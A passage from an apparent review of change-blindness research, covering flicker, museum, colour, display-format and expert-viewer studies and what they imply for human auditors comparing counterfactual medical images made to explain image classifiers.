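In their follow-up, Rensink and colleagues tested whether the blank, which covers the whole picture, wipes out the viewer's memory of the scene. They replaced it with six small checkered patches, called splats, that never covered the part of the picture that changed. Each patch measured 2 by 2.5 degrees, in a picture of 27 by 18 degrees, and appeared for 80 milliseconds.

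Viewers still needed 3.2 alternations to notice changes to central interests and 5.2 for marginal ones, compared with 1.4 when nothing interrupted the view. The extra 3.8 alternations for marginal interests amount to between seven and eight showings, because each version appeared twice before the switch. If viewers check one item per showing, that is roughly enough time to look at all six splats and then at the altered object. The splats apparently delayed viewers by drawing their attention elsewhere, even though the change stayed visible.

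A conspicuous difference between two still images might compete for attention as the splats did. If pigment darkens in several places, an auditor may check each one before looking at the background. This comparison is looser than the one with central and marginal interests, because the splats were sudden flashes, which attract attention more strongly than a static patch of pigment.

Researchers disagree about how much people remember of an object once their attention has moved on. Rensink and colleagues hold that a person can see an object change only while attending to it, and that new images otherwise overwrite old ones. *The Role of Fixation Position in Detecting Scene Changes Across Saccades* describes an experiment in which objects vanished or rotated while the viewer's eyes were moving. Viewers often missed these changes, even though they had been told to memorise the scene and watch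 for them. But they sometimes noticed a change later, when their eyes returned to the altered spot, which would be hard to explain if they had kept no memory of the original object. *Accurate visual memory for previously attended objects* likewise argues that people retain detailed memories of things they have attended to. These findings give auditors a good reason to go back over a pair of images after the first comparison.

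But people can look directly at a change and miss it. In *Picture Changes During Blinks*, O'Regan, Deubel and colleagues altered a scene each time the viewer blinked and recorded where the viewer was looking. Viewers noticed changes more often when their eyes were close to them, but they still missed more than 40% of those within one degree of where they were looking. Eye-tracking could therefore show that an auditor never looked at the edge of a picture, but not that they had compared everything they did look at.

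### The museum study

In most change-blindness experiments, the experimenter makes a single change to a picture. *A Comparison of Change Blindness in Real-World and On-Screen Viewing* (Attwood, Kennard and colleagues, 2018) instead used 12 pairs of objects from the Ashmolean Museum in Oxford, including Japanese prints, Iranian tiles, Anglo-Saxon brooches and English silver. Craftsmen had made the objects in each pair to look alike, but they differed through manufacture or wear. As with an auditor's image pairs, the objects could differ in several ways at once, and the viewers did not know how many differences to expect.

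The 62 participants were mostly students. They looked at one object in a pair for a second, turned to the other for a second, and then wrote down any differences they had noticed. Goggles narrowed their field of view so that they could not glance back and forth. Half of the participants saw the objects directly and half saw them on a screen, and the average result did not differ significantly between the two groups. The team counted a participant as change blind for a pair if the participant named no difference correctly.

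On average, participants were change blind for 45% of the pairs, but the rate varied by pair from about 5% to 83%. The table gives the three hardest and the three easiest pairs. The other six ranged from 22% to 71%.

| Pair | Differences | Participants who named none |
|---|---|---|
| Athenian oil flasks | The painted figure holds a bowl on one and an incense burner on the other | 83% |
| Silver flasks | The tip at the top is out of place on one | 82% |
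| Prints of a wave | Slight shifts of hue in the border and a box of writing | 79% |
| Prints of an eagle | The sky is dark blue or light blue; the boxes of writing are pink and red or green and orange | 13% |
| Tiles with an interlacing pattern | One has a damaged corner, the other an extra piece of cement | 11% |
| Star-shaped tiles | The central designs differ, and one tile has lost a point | 5% |

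Attwood and colleagues conclude that the visible area of the change and its contrast mattered most. The type of attribute seems to have mattered less, because both the hard and the easy pairs included differences of colour, design and damage. Both pairs of prints differed in colour, for example, but the difference between the eagle prints was stronger and covered much more of the picture. But the team drew their conclusion from the objects after the experiment and did not vary area and contrast independently.

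The bowl and the incense burner also give a reason not to rely on central interest alone. Five out of six participants failed to report the difference, even though an object in a figure's hand is hardly a background detail and a scholar of Greek pottery would care a great deal about it. For the same reason, an auditor could miss a small change inside the lesion in a medical image.

The scoring overstates how well participants did in one way and understates it in another. A person who named one of several differences counted as a success, however many others they missed. Suppose a pair has two differences and viewers notice each 60% of the time, independently. Viewers would miss 40% of the differences, but only 16% of viewers (0.4 × 0.4) would name neither. On the other hand, a person who sensed that something was different but described it wrongly counted as change blind. Attwood and colleagues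 also regret not including a pair of identical objects, which would have shown how often people report differences that don't exist.

### Changes of colour

*A Three-Feature Model to Predict Colour Change Blindness* reports the most detailed colour experiment considered here. The researchers recoloured one object in each of 100 cartoon scenes. In a flicker task, viewers had up to a minute to click on the difference. They knew that each pair contained exactly one difference, but their instructions did not mention colour. The results cover 60 viewers, after the researchers excluded six others who made too many errors or missed too many changes.

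The median colour difference was 5.3 units on a scale where one unit is roughly a just-noticeable difference, and even the weakest change measured 1.2 units. All the changes were therefore visible in principle, but some took most viewers a long time to find. Typical detection times fell into two clusters, separated at about 36 seconds. For many scenes, a substantial number of viewers took much longer than the rest or never found the change. The slower viewers were older on average (38.6 years, versus 29.1 for the faster ones).

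The model predicts the typical detection time for a pair from three quantities:

predicted time = b₁ · C + b₂ · S + b₃ · E

C is the average colour difference across the changed pixels. S is the salience imbalance, a measure of how differently the two versions attract the eye. E measures how many pairs the viewers had already seen in the experiment. The weights b₁, b₂ and b₃ come from fitting the model to part of the data. On the remaining pairs, the model's difficulty ranking had a correlation of 0.63 with the actual ranking, where 1 is a perfect match. A classifier based on the same three quantities sorted pairs into easy and hard with 85% accuracy. The predicted times were less precise, with a typical error of about 15 seconds, and the model predicted individual viewers' times poorly.

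Unexpectedly, pairs with larger colour differences took longer to solve. This may be because C ignores the size of the object, and the smaller objects happened to receive the stronger colour changes. Pairs that came later in the session also took longer, although the paper describes practice as helpful. These correlations are weak evidence that auditors notice faint colour changes more easily than strong ones, or that they get worse with practice. As expected, viewers found changes with a larger salience imbalance sooner.

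The way the model computes this imbalance is interesting for an audit, because it bears on tints that cover the whole picture. A mathematical procedure, the discrete cosine transform, describes each colour channel as a sum of wave patterns, from a completely flat one to very fine ripples. Each pattern has a coefficient that gives its strength and its sign. The salience imbalance is the share of coefficients whose sign differs between the two versions:

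S = (number of coefficients with a different sign) / (total number of coefficients)

Recolouring one object affects many wave patterns, because the object has edges. A perfectly even tint adds the same amount to every pixel of a channel, so it affects only the coefficient of the flat pattern. In a picture with a million pixels, that is one coefficient in a million for each channel, and S is practically zero. Based on S alone, the model would predict that an even tint is among the hardest changes to notice. The researchers fitted the model to recoloured objects and did not test tints, so someone would need to check this prediction with viewers.

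Another result from Rensink and colleagues suggests that colour changes may be harder to find in still images, which provide no motion signal, than in the flicker task. When they replaced the grey blanks with red ones of equal brightness, viewers took longer to find colour changes in marginal interests, but the switch did not significantly affect the other types of change. They attribute this to grey blanks preserving some of the motion signal from a colour change, which helps viewers a little in the standard task.

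Viewers are better at spotting colour changes when they expect them. Rensink and colleagues cite as evidence a line of work that includes *The Stability Of Color, Location, And Object Presence In Mental Representations* (Aginsky, Tarr and Rensink, 1997), which compared changes of colour, location and object presence in a flicker task. An auditor could use this by going through a set of image pairs once looking only for colour changes.

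### Objects, layout and diffuse changes

The flicker experiments of 1997 cannot show whether people notice an added object more easily than a change in an existing one, because Rensink and colleagues did not make the three types of change equally conspicuous. In the experiment with splats, viewers took somewhat longer to notice a central object that came and went than one that moved. The team points out that an object that comes and goes is visible only half the time, so viewers have fewer chances to examine it. The same may apply to an image pair in which only one copy contains a hair or a ruler, because an auditor who starts from the other copy sees no object there to prompt a comparison.

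Davies (2006), summarising a later paper by Aginsky and Tarr, writes that people take in the general structure of a scene at first glance but need further attention to remember details such as colour. Auditors may therefore notice sooner when a generator changes a mole's outline than when it changes the mole's shade. This advantage probably applies only to the main structure of the picture, since viewers in the flicker experiments were slow to notice when a marginal object moved.

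None of these experiments changed only the texture of a surface or only the size of an object, so they provide no hit rate for either kind of change. The gap for texture is serious because an audit of medical images may depend heavily on noticing texture changes.

Diffuse changes are almost as poorly covered. A tint shifts all the colours together and leaves none unchanged for comparison, whereas the sky in the prints of the eagle was next to parts that kept their colours. The tint's large area might still make it easy to notice, as with the sky, but people can miss a change that affects an entire picture. Experimenters displayed a scene as alternating strips, with grey bars hiding the parts in between, and swapped the strips and the bars while the viewer's eyes were moving. Every point in the picture changed, but viewers failed to notice. However, the scene behind the bars remained the same,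 and viewers saw the two versions one after the other, so the result shows only that a large area does not guarantee detection.

### Surprise and overconfidence

In some of the most famous examples of change blindness, people had no reason to expect a change. Simons and Ambinder (2005) recall that half of the observers in one experiment did not notice when two people in a photograph swapped heads. In another, half did not notice when a different person replaced the stranger they were talking to. Auditors are in a better position because they know the images differ.

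Beck, Levin and Angelone (2007), in *Change blindness blindness*, measured how much knowing to look for changes helps people find them. They photographed scenes such as a living room and an office, with between 4 and 11 objects in each, and replaced one object with another. Viewers saw the first picture for two seconds, then a white screen for a fifth of a second, then the second picture. The 23 people who were looking for changes found 78% of them. Another 102 people searched the first picture for a pair of glasses, which it did not contain, and learned only afterwards that an object had changed. In this group, 38% could name the new object.

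More objects made both tasks harder. People looking for changes found 96% of them in scenes with four objects, but 50% with ten and 68% with eleven. Among people searching for glasses, the share who noticed the change fell from 65% with four objects to 9% with ten. Busy images therefore hinder even viewers who expect a change, though much less than they hinder viewers with a different task.

The team also showed other people the same pictures, with arrows pointing to the change, and asked whether they would have noticed it without the arrows. When these participants imagined looking for changes, they predicted that they would notice 71% of them, close to the actual 78%. When they imagined that the change came as a surprise, 20 of 24 thought they would have noticed most of the changes, but the actual success rate was only 38%. Beck and colleagues call this error "change blindness blindness".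 They cite an earlier, more extreme result from Levin and colleagues, who found that people expected to detect 83% of changes that only 11% of viewers had noticed.

Auditors resemble the participants who were looking for changes, so the laboratory results do not suggest that they will greatly overestimate their overall performance. But an auditor who concentrates on the lesion may be closer to the participants who were searching for glasses, and risks being overconfident about noticing changes in the lighting or at the edge of the picture. Anyone who reads the audit's findings afterwards is in a similar position to the participants who saw the arrows. Once somebody has pointed out a pink tint, readers can easily believe that no competent auditor would have missed it.

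People also underestimated the effect of a crowded scene. With each additional object, the share of changes found by viewers who were looking for them fell by about 7 percentage points, while the predicted share fell by only about 3. So even when people judge their average performance well, their confidence is a poor guide to which images they will find difficult.

### Viewing time

The museum study's figure of 45% depends heavily on brief viewing and should not be used as an estimate for an audit. Attwood and colleagues chose a viewing time of one second so that participants would miss about half of the differences. In preliminary trials with photographs of the same objects, viewers missed the difference in 57% of the pairs when they saw each photograph for a quarter of a second, 20% at two seconds, and 15% at five. The gap between the photographs also varied, from a quarter of a second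 to two seconds, so the trials do not isolate the effect of viewing time. They suggest that a few extra seconds of viewing prevent many of the misses, but not all.

The order of difficulty among the museum pairs is more likely to carry over. A longer look gives people more chances to compare the objects, but to notice a small, low-contrast difference they still have to compare exactly the right part. In the cartoon experiment, viewers had a minute for each pair, and some still failed to find a single recoloured object.

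The dermatologists who reviewed image pairs for DeGrave and colleagues took about 90 seconds per pair, including time to write down what they saw. Viewers in the flicker experiments needed only 11 seconds, on average, to find a change in a marginal interest, but they knew that each picture contained one change, so they could search until they found it and then stop. An auditor doesn't know how many attributes differ, so one who notices the darker pigment after five seconds can't tell whether another minute of looking would also reveal a tint.

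## Experiments on how the two images are shown

The organisers of an audit can't do much about an auditor's memory, but they can show the two images side by side, switch between them in one spot, morph one into the other, or colour in the differences. In experiments with simple pictures, people missed a fifth of the changes with one display method and almost none with another.

### Four ways to show the same pair

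Radiologists have no agreed way of arranging an earlier and a later scan for comparison. Some put them side by side, others one above the other. Poom and Fällmar (2022), in *Spotting the difference between pairs of nearly identical Perlin images*, tested whether the arrangement matters. They made 30 pairs of grey images from Perlin noise, a film-effects technique that produces soft, cloudy patterns a little like tissue in a scan. The images in each pair were identical except for a blurred light or dark spot in one, about 2 cm wide in a picture 8.7 cm across. Nobody could find the spot from one image alone, so viewers had to compare the two.

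Thirty people saw all 30 pairs in four formats. Two formats showed both images at once, 3 cm apart, either side by side or one above the other. The other two showed the images alternately in the same place for 0.4 seconds each, with or without a blank gap of 0.2 seconds. Viewers had 30 seconds to press a button when they saw the difference, and then clicked where they had seen it. A click more than 1 cm from the centre of the spot counted as a miss.

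| Format | All misses | No response within 30 seconds | Response, but wrong place | Average time when successful |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One above the other | 43% | 6% | about 37% | about 9 seconds |
| Side by side | 23% | 7% | about 16% | about 9 seconds |
| Alternating with a gap | 19% | 2.4% | about 17% | about 6 seconds |
| Alternating without a gap | 0.3% | 0% | 0.3% | shorter still |

The figures for wrong places are the total misses minus the failures to respond. Poom and Fällmar count only the failures to respond as certain cases of change blindness, and by that measure stacked images were no worse than side-by-side images. The stacked format did badly because viewers so often thought they had found the change but pointed to the wrong place. Clumsy clicking can't explain these errors, since they almost never happened when the images alternated without a gap. In an audit, such errors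 could do more harm than failing to report a difference, because an auditor who is sure of having seen one may record an attribute that didn't change.

Twelve of the 30 viewers did significantly worse with stacked images than with images side by side, and none did significantly better. Poom and Fällmar suggest this may be because vertical eye movements are less precise, or because people have less practice at comparing things vertically. They also report that a few viewers of stacked images did no better than chance, which they put at 8.3%, but their calculation doubles the area of the target circle. A random click would have succeeded about 4% of the time, so fewer of these viewers may have been guessing than the paper implies.

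Viewers saw the same 30 pairs in all four formats, and the format without a gap always came last, so by then they had seen every pair three times. Practice may have helped a little, but it can hardly explain a fall from 19% to 0.3%, and the flicker experiments of 1997 also found that removing the blank made changes easy to see. The other limits matter more for an audit. Every pair contained exactly one local difference in brightness, so the study provides no false-alarm rate for unchanged pairs and no evidence about colour tints. The viewers were not radiologists, who usually work with larger images on separate monitors. The ranking of the formats is therefore more likely than the percentages to hold in other settings.

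### Why alternation without a gap works

Alternating the two images has two possible advantages. First, both images appear in the same place, so viewers don't have to move their eyes between them and have only half the area to search, as Men, Lin and colleagues (2021) point out in *Subjective Image Quality Assessment with Boosted Triplet Comparisons*. Second, if one image follows the other without a gap, the change produces the motion signal that normally draws attention.

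The noise images help to separate the two advantages. Alternation with a gap has only the first, and it saved viewers about three seconds per search, but they did not miss significantly fewer spots in total than with side-by-side images. Most of the improvement in accuracy must therefore come from the motion signal.

Men and colleagues measured the effect of flicker on fainter differences. They distorted ten photographs in seven ways, including blur, noise and colour smearing, at twelve strengths of up to three just-noticeable differences. Online workers saw the original between two distorted versions and chose the version that looked more like it. In the flicker condition, each version alternated with the original at 8 Hz, near the rate at which the eye is most sensitive to contrast changes, and workers chose the one that flickered more. Workers were right 77% of the time with still images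 and 85% with flicker, compared with 50% for guessing.

Most of these distortions affect the whole picture, so the experiment offers some support for using flicker on diffuse changes, although it did not include an even tint. But the workers had an easier job than an auditor, because they only had to say which version flickered more, not what was different. Frey, Koenig and colleagues (2024) studied slow changes in *A novel, semi-automatic procedure for generating slow change blindness stimuli*, and made even their "quick" changes last a full second. They reasoned that a viewer may notice an instantaneous change without knowing what the picture looked like before. An auditor may likewise need flicker to find a change and still images to describe it.

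In *Fine-grained subjective visual quality assessment for high-fidelity compressed images*, Testolina, Jenadeleh and colleagues (2024) used a manual switching button in a proposed standard for judging image compression. Viewers could switch between the original and the compressed picture up to twice a second, and a label showed which one was on screen. The paper compared this with a display that combined automatic flicker at 10 Hz, magnification and doubled pixel differences. The combined display made the differences appear about twice as large, so viewers could detect distortions about half as strong, but the comparison doesn't show how much of this was due to flicker.

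Switching by hand has also helped radiologists, though less dramatically. Drew and colleagues asked them to compare mammograms that showed an abnormality with normal ones taken from the same patients two or three years earlier. According to a review by Wu and Wolfe (2019), *Eye Movements in Medical Image Perception*, switching between the images in one place was about 15% faster and about 6% more accurate than viewing them side by side. The time saved seems to come from fewer eye movements, but the gain in accuracy needs more study. The benefit may be modest partly because mammograms taken years apart never match exactly. Drew, Aizenman and colleagues (2016) note in *Image toggling saves time in mammography* that switching reveals even subtle differences between perfectly aligned images, but people can miss substantial ones if the images are misaligned.

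### The cost of flicker for generated images

Alternation draws attention to every difference, whether or not it matters to the audited model. This is a problem if the generator rebuilds the whole picture, because the copy then differs slightly from the original almost everywhere. In *Gifsplanation via Latent Shift*, Cohen, Brooks and colleagues (2021) had a generator rebuild chest X-rays without making any deliberate change, then ran several disease classifiers on the results. The classifiers' scores fell by an average of 0.12 on a scale from 0 to 1 for patients who had the disease in question, and by 0.04 for patients without it. The rebuilding had apparently removed features that the classifiers use.

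If an auditor alternates the original with the altered copy, this reconstruction noise will flicker along with the intended change. At worst, the noise could hide the important change, much as the blank does in the flicker task, although no experiment has tested this with counterfactual images.

Organisers can avoid part of the problem by alternating two generated copies, like those in the dermatology audit, since these share much of the reconstruction noise. They can also compare the altered copy with an unaltered reconstruction instead of the original photograph. Neither option removes the unrelated changes that the generator makes only when it alters the picture to change the classifier's answer. Flicker would make these changes easier to see too, so organisers who use it should expect longer lists of differences and will need another way to test which ones affect the model's score.

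### Gradual change

Many counterfactual methods can also produce the steps between the two images, which can be shown as a smooth animation. A smooth change produces a much weaker motion signal than a sudden one. For *Change blindness in the absence of a visual disruption*, Simons, Franconeri and Reimer (2000) turned pairs of photographs into 12-second films in which one object slowly appeared, disappeared or changed colour. Viewers searched for the change and clicked on it at the end. A second group saw the first photograph for about 11 seconds, a blank for a quarter of a second, and then the second photograph. A third group saw the first photograph switch directly to the second.

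| Type of change | Found in a slow fade | Found across a blank | Found in an instant swap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Object appears or disappears | 64% | 57% | 97% |
| Object changes colour | 31% | 41% | 92% |

For objects, the difference between the fade and the blank could be due to chance. For colours, viewers did significantly worse with the fade, although the change was in full view throughout. Simons and colleagues offer two reasons. First, a half-faded object looks odd, which may help viewers notice it, whereas every intermediate colour looks normal. Second, people who expect a blank try to memorise the first picture, while people who watch a fade may rely on noticing the change as it happens. One participant in a pilot study chose to memorise even with the fade, studying the opening frame and then closing her eyes until the end of the film.

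Even the figures for slow fades slightly overstate how often people saw the change, because some could have guessed it. Simons and colleagues showed other people a single photograph and asked them to guess what might change. Those guesses picked out the right place for 16% of the object changes and 20% of the colour changes.

Frey and colleagues found much lower rates with viewers who knew only that some features might change. Each of 923 people watched one 20-second cartoon in which a large, central area changed colour over 16 seconds, while one to three other features changed within a second. Viewers reported 12% of the slow changes and 44% of the quick ones. In three of the cartoons the colour went slowly from yellow to orange and nobody noticed, but nearly 80% of viewers reported the same colour change when it happened quickly.

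A slow change may also distort what people see at the end. Frey and Whitney (2026), in *Slow change blindness from serial dependence*, showed 198 people a cartoon couch that slowly changed hue for up to 40 seconds. Afterwards, 78% said they had not noticed any change. When asked to match the couch's final colour while it was still on the screen, viewers tended to choose one from earlier in the sequence. Frey and Whitney attribute this to serial dependence, the visual system's tendency to blend an object's current appearance with its recent appearance. In support of this, the error was much smaller when the couch suddenly turned into a boat of the same colour. These viewers had no reason to expect a colour change, so the 78% figure is a poor estimate of how many auditors would miss one. But a smaller bias also appeared in a laboratory version with 12 people who knew the task. An auditor watching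 a slow morph might therefore notice a pink tint and still underestimate it.

These results are a good reason not to rely on slow animations, especially for finding colour changes. A fast loop should work better because it produces a stronger signal and gives the viewer many chances to notice the change. How the loop restarts may also matter, since jumping from the last frame back to the first suddenly swaps the two extremes on every repetition, while playing the frames forwards and then backwards avoids this.

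Some researchers print the steps as a row of still images instead. A row produces no motion signal, and it divides the change into small steps. Suppose the two ends of a row of seven images differ in overall colour by 12 units of ΔE. If the steps are equal, neighbouring images differ by only 2 units, which is below the threshold of about 2.64 that researchers measured for paired clinical photographs. An auditor who compares each image with the next could then miss a tint that would be easy to see between the first and last images. The row does show whether an attribute grows steadily as the model's score rises, so it may be more useful for confirming a change than for finding one.

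### Animated counterfactuals of chest X-rays

Cohen and colleagues tested an animated display with radiologists. Their generator is an autoencoder, a network that compresses a picture into a shorter list of numbers and rebuilds the picture from the list. To make an altered copy, the method shifts these numbers in the direction that changes the classifier's score fastest:

z_λ = z + λ · ∂f(D(z))/∂z,  x′_λ = D(z_λ)

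Here z is the list for the original X-ray, D is the part of the network that rebuilds pictures, f is the classifier and λ is the strength of the edit. A positive λ raises the score and a negative one lowers it. If λ is too small, the classifier's answer doesn't change, and if it is too large, the picture becomes distorted. Cohen and colleagues chose a range of λ that lowered the score by up to 30% and raised it by up to 5%, and joined the resulting pictures into a short, looping video. They made most of the range negative because the signs of disease seemed clearest when the video removed them.

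Two radiologists, with 2 and 12 years of experience, reviewed 240 X-rays in which the classifier had detected one of six conditions. Half of these predictions were wrong. The radiologists saw each case twice, once with three standard heat maps and once with the animation next to a map of the differences. Each time, they rated their confidence in the prediction from 1 to 5. A perfect explanation would raise their confidence in correct predictions and lower it in wrong ones.

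The animation raised the radiologists' confidence in correct predictions by an average of 0.15 points, a small but statistically significant gain. Their confidence in wrong predictions also rose, by 0.04 points, which could be due to chance. So they got no better at catching the classifier's mistakes. *The Effect of Counterfactuals on Reading Chest X-rays* (2023), a short report on the same experiment, finds more encouraging results for masses, where confidence rose by 0.25 points for correct predictions and fell by 0.15 for wrong ones. This is weak evidence because it was the best result among six conditions.

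The radiologists' comments are more relevant to an audit. The classifier sometimes mistook a port, a device implanted under the skin, for a mass, and the animation made this clear by shrinking the port. One radiologist was also sure that the classifier sometimes diagnosed a pneumothorax, air trapped around the lung, only because the image showed a chest tube, which doctors insert to treat the condition. An audit should find spurious attributes like this one. But the radiologist had also seen the heat maps, so it is unclear how much the animation contributed.

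The experiment did not measure how many changes the radiologists noticed, and it had no list of the classifier's true reasons. It also can't separate the effects of the animation and the difference map, because the two always appeared together. Judging by the initials, one of the two radiologists seems to have been a co-author and may have hoped that the new method would do well. The study therefore shows that experts can use an animation to recognise certain faults, particularly when an object visibly shrinks, but it provides no evidence that animations reveal more than an instant switch between the two images would.

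### Difference maps and subtraction

A difference map takes the search out of the auditor's hands, because a program compares the images and colours the places where they differ. Cohen and colleagues compute theirs by comparing every frame of the animation with an unaltered reconstruction and keeping the largest difference at each pixel:

map(p) = max over λ of |x′_λ(p) − x′(p)|

Here p is a pixel and x′ is the unaltered reconstruction. Using the reconstruction instead of the original X-ray keeps most of the reconstruction noise out of the map.

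The formula takes absolute values, so a spot that became darker looks the same on the map as one that became lighter. Changes spread across the whole picture are a bigger problem. Suppose an edit darkens a mole by 60 units out of 255 and shifts the whole picture by 4 units. If the largest difference appears as white on the map, the shift appears at 4/60, or about 7%, of full brightness. An auditor would probably mistake this uniform, nearly black background for no change. Maps that show only the strongest differences would omit the shift completely. Organisers could reduce this risk by stating the average difference in colour next to the map.

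The maps can still provide useful clues about location. Cohen and colleagues measured how well their maps matched the areas experts had marked as diseased by dividing the overlap by the total area they covered together. For pneumothorax, the score was only 0.02 out of 1, although the classifier recognised the condition fairly well. The researchers consider several explanations, including faulty expert markings, but the mismatch fits the radiologist's suspicion about chest tubes.

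However, a good match doesn't guarantee an explanation that people can understand. When Cohen and colleagues allowed the autoencoder to keep more detail, its maps matched the experts' markings better, but the changes became spotty and no longer seemed related to the disease.

Radiologists have long used subtraction to remove whatever two images have in common. In subtraction angiography, they take an X-ray before and after injecting a contrast agent, then subtract the first from the second to leave mainly the blood vessels. If the patient moves in between, the edges of bones appear as false differences. Counterfactual images avoid this problem if the generator keeps everything in place, but redrawn texture can have a similar effect. Poom and Fällmar likewise note that a program could easily find the spot in their noise images by subtraction because nothing else differed, but that adding separate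 noise to one of the images would make the task hard even for a machine. So subtraction may work in hospitals without working for an audit, where the generator may change the whole picture.

### Exaggeration and single attributes

If a change is too faint to see, organisers can exaggerate it. The simplest way is to multiply the difference between the images at every pixel:

amplified copy = x + k · (x′ − x)

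With k = 2, every difference doubles. A tint of 1.5 ΔE units, which is below the threshold of visibility, would become roughly 3 units, just above the threshold.

In the experiment by Men and colleagues, amplification and magnification each raised the share of correct answers from 77% to 80% when used alone. Flicker helped more than either, and flicker combined with magnification did best, at 88%. The largest gains came with the faintest distortions. When a distorted picture differed from the original by only a quarter of a just-noticeable difference, workers recognised the distorted one 52% of the time in the plain display, which is hardly better than guessing. With flicker, amplification and magnification together, they did so 88% of the time. For strong distortions, amplification alone made people slightly less sensitive to further differences, partly because pixel values can't go below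 0 or above 255. Amplification is therefore best kept for pairs in which auditors can see little or no difference.

Exaggeration also amplifies any smoothing or noise from the generator. Testolina and colleagues found that their combined display enlarged apparent differences more for some pictures and types of distortion than for others. The attribute that looks most prominent in an exaggerated pair may therefore not be the most prominent in the original pair. Organisers should also run the audited model on the exaggerated copy, since the model may score it differently from the unexaggerated one.

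The alternative is to use the generator to make a stronger edit. This keeps the picture more realistic than multiplying pixel differences does, but it can introduce other changes, such as the altered blood vessel shapes in the retinal photographs. Auditors should therefore treat the result as a new counterfactual, not as a clearer view of the old one.

Showing auditors one attribute at a time would prevent one change from distracting them from another. If they saw only the tint change, for example, darker pigment couldn't draw their attention away from it. Viewers in the flicker experiments found a change much sooner when given a word or two about where to look, which supports the idea indirectly. But removing distractions may not be enough if the display itself is poor. Frey and colleagues repeated their slow colour changes without any quick changes, and viewers still reported only 4 out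 of 174.

The format also depends on a generator that can separate the attributes, and it may miss cases where the audited model responds only when several attributes change together. If people have to choose the attributes beforehand, the format is poorly suited to an open audit. No hit rates are available for this format in an audit, so the argument for using it is based on inference.

The table compares the formats as tools for an auditor, but none of the evidence comes from an experiment that counted how many known changes auditors noticed in counterfactual images.

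| Format | What it reveals | What it can hide | Strength of the evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Side by side | The nature of a change, once the viewer has found it | Small, faint or marginal changes | Good for local changes in simple pictures |
| One above the other | The same | The same, with more errors about location | One experiment, by Poom and Fällmar |
| Alternation with a gap | Differences in one place, with fewer eye movements | About as much as side by side | Good: the noise images and the flicker experiments agree |
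| Alternation without a gap | Small, faint and some diffuse changes | The relevant change, if the whole picture flickers | Strong for clean pairs, untested for generated ones |
| Slow morph | The course of the edit | Gradual changes, especially of colour | Good: three studies, none with generated counterfactuals |
| Short, looping animation | Objects that shrink or disappear | Not measured | Weak: two radiologists rated their confidence |
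| Row of intermediate images | Whether a change grows steadily | Faint differences between neighbours | Inference only |
| Difference map | The location and size of a change | Its nature and direction, and even tints | Weak: Cohen and colleagues tested it only alongside an animation |
| Amplified differences | Changes near or below the threshold of visibility | The true strength of a change, and which differences are noise | Good for distorted photographs, in Men and colleagues' experiment |
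| One attribute at a time | The appearance of a single attribute | Combinations, and attributes that the generator can't separate | Inference only |

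## Studies of expert viewers

Organisers of medical audits usually recruit specialists, whereas most laboratory experiments use untrained volunteers. They do so partly because specialists know the terms for clinical signs and partly because they hope specialists will see more. Research on vets, radiologists, fingerprint examiners and other trained viewers supports this hope for the kinds of image they work with. It supports it less for changes that have no meaning in their work, which include many spurious attributes.

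### Changes in familiar pictures

In 2000, Werner and Thies tested how well experts and novices noticed changes in photographs of American football. The experts were players, coaches and referees from a German league, and the novices were students with little or no experience of the game. According to a summary in *Eyes-On Training and Radiological Expertise* (Beck, Martin and colleagues, 2013), the experts were faster and more accurate at finding changes that mattered to the game, such as an added ball. The groups did not differ on changes that didn't matter, such as a new colour for the referee's glove, or on changes to traffic scenes. Similarly, Reingold and others found that chess experts noticed changes on the board sooner than weaker players when the pieces stood as in a real game, but not when they stood at random.

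Beck and colleagues edited pairs of animal X-rays so that they differed in one diagnostically important detail, such as a fracture that had healed or a white mass that had vanished from the abdomen. Nineteen vets, 18 academics from other departments and 24 undergraduates looked for the changes in a flicker task, with up to three minutes for each pair. They also searched everyday scenes.

| Group | Changes found in X-rays | Changes found in everyday scenes | Average time for X-rays | Average time for everyday scenes |
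|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vets | 96% | 94% | 6.4 seconds | 8.2 seconds |
| Other academics | 79% | 93% | 11.1 seconds | 8.3 seconds |
| Undergraduates | 74% | 90% | 9.4 seconds | 6.5 seconds |

The vets' advantage was large for X-rays, but for everyday scenes the differences in accuracy could be due to chance. Nearly all the errors were clicks in the wrong place, as with the stacked noise images in Poom and Fällmar's experiment. An auditor without medical training might therefore report false clinical changes as well as miss real ones.

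The vets had 1 to 26 years of experience, but those with more did no better. In a companion experiment with veterinary students, only those who had completed a four-week radiology rotation did better on X-rays than on everyday scenes. Audit organisers may therefore gain little by insisting on the most senior specialists, as long as all the auditors have had proper practice with the type of image.

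The student experiment is also a reason not to expect hit rates of 96% in an audit. Students saw one image for four seconds, a blank for 0.8 seconds and a second image for four seconds, then said whether anything had changed. Half of the pairs were identical. The students who had done the rotation scored only 0.60 for X-rays on a sensitivity scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. The vets, by contrast, could watch the images alternate many times and, unlike an auditor, knew how many changes to look for.

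### Changes that do not matter in the field

The football result would be a problem for audits if it held generally, because a spurious attribute is one that should not matter to a specialist. Later experiments only partly support the result.

*Attention differences in viewing physics diagrams among experts and novices* (Morphew, Mestre and colleagues, 2015) used a flicker task with 30 pairs of diagrams like those in physics exercises. Half of the changes were relevant, meaning that they altered the physics of the situation. The experts, 19 graduate teaching assistants, found the relevant changes about half a second sooner on average. They missed 1.75% of the relevant changes and 3.86% of the irrelevant ones, while students on an introductory physics course missed 4.00% and 4.67%. So the experts were no worse than the students at finding irrelevant changes, and the diagrams were simple enough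 for both groups to find nearly all the changes.

Experts may be more selective when they don't expect a change. In *Change blindness as a means of studying expertise in physics* (2010), Feil and Mestre asked people to explain the answer to a physics question and swapped the diagram while the participants were distracted. According to Morphew and colleagues, the experts noticed the swap only if it significantly altered the physics. Most novices missed even those swaps, except for those who already understood the physics well. The two experiments differ in other ways too, but together they suggest that telling experts to look for changes makes them less likely to overlook irrelevant ones.

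Fingerprint examiners routinely compare pairs of images, so they are a good proxy for auditors. In *The effect of expertise, target usefulness and image structure on visual search*, Robson, Tangen and Searston (2021) tested 44 accredited examiners and 44 novices of similar age and education. Participants saw two copies of a fingerprint side by side. In one copy, the team had replaced a round patch, about 4% of the picture, with different ridge detail. Some patches covered features that help identify a print, such as the point where two parallel ridges separate, and others covered smudges or unremarkable ridges. The team had predicted that examiners would do better than novices only on the useful features.

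The examiners did better than the novices on both useful and less useful features. On a combined measure of speed and accuracy, where the average is 0 and the standard deviation is 1, examiners scored 1.28 and novices 0.49 for useful features. For less useful features, the scores were 1.02 and 0.11, so the gap was no smaller. The gap disappeared when the team scrambled the prints.

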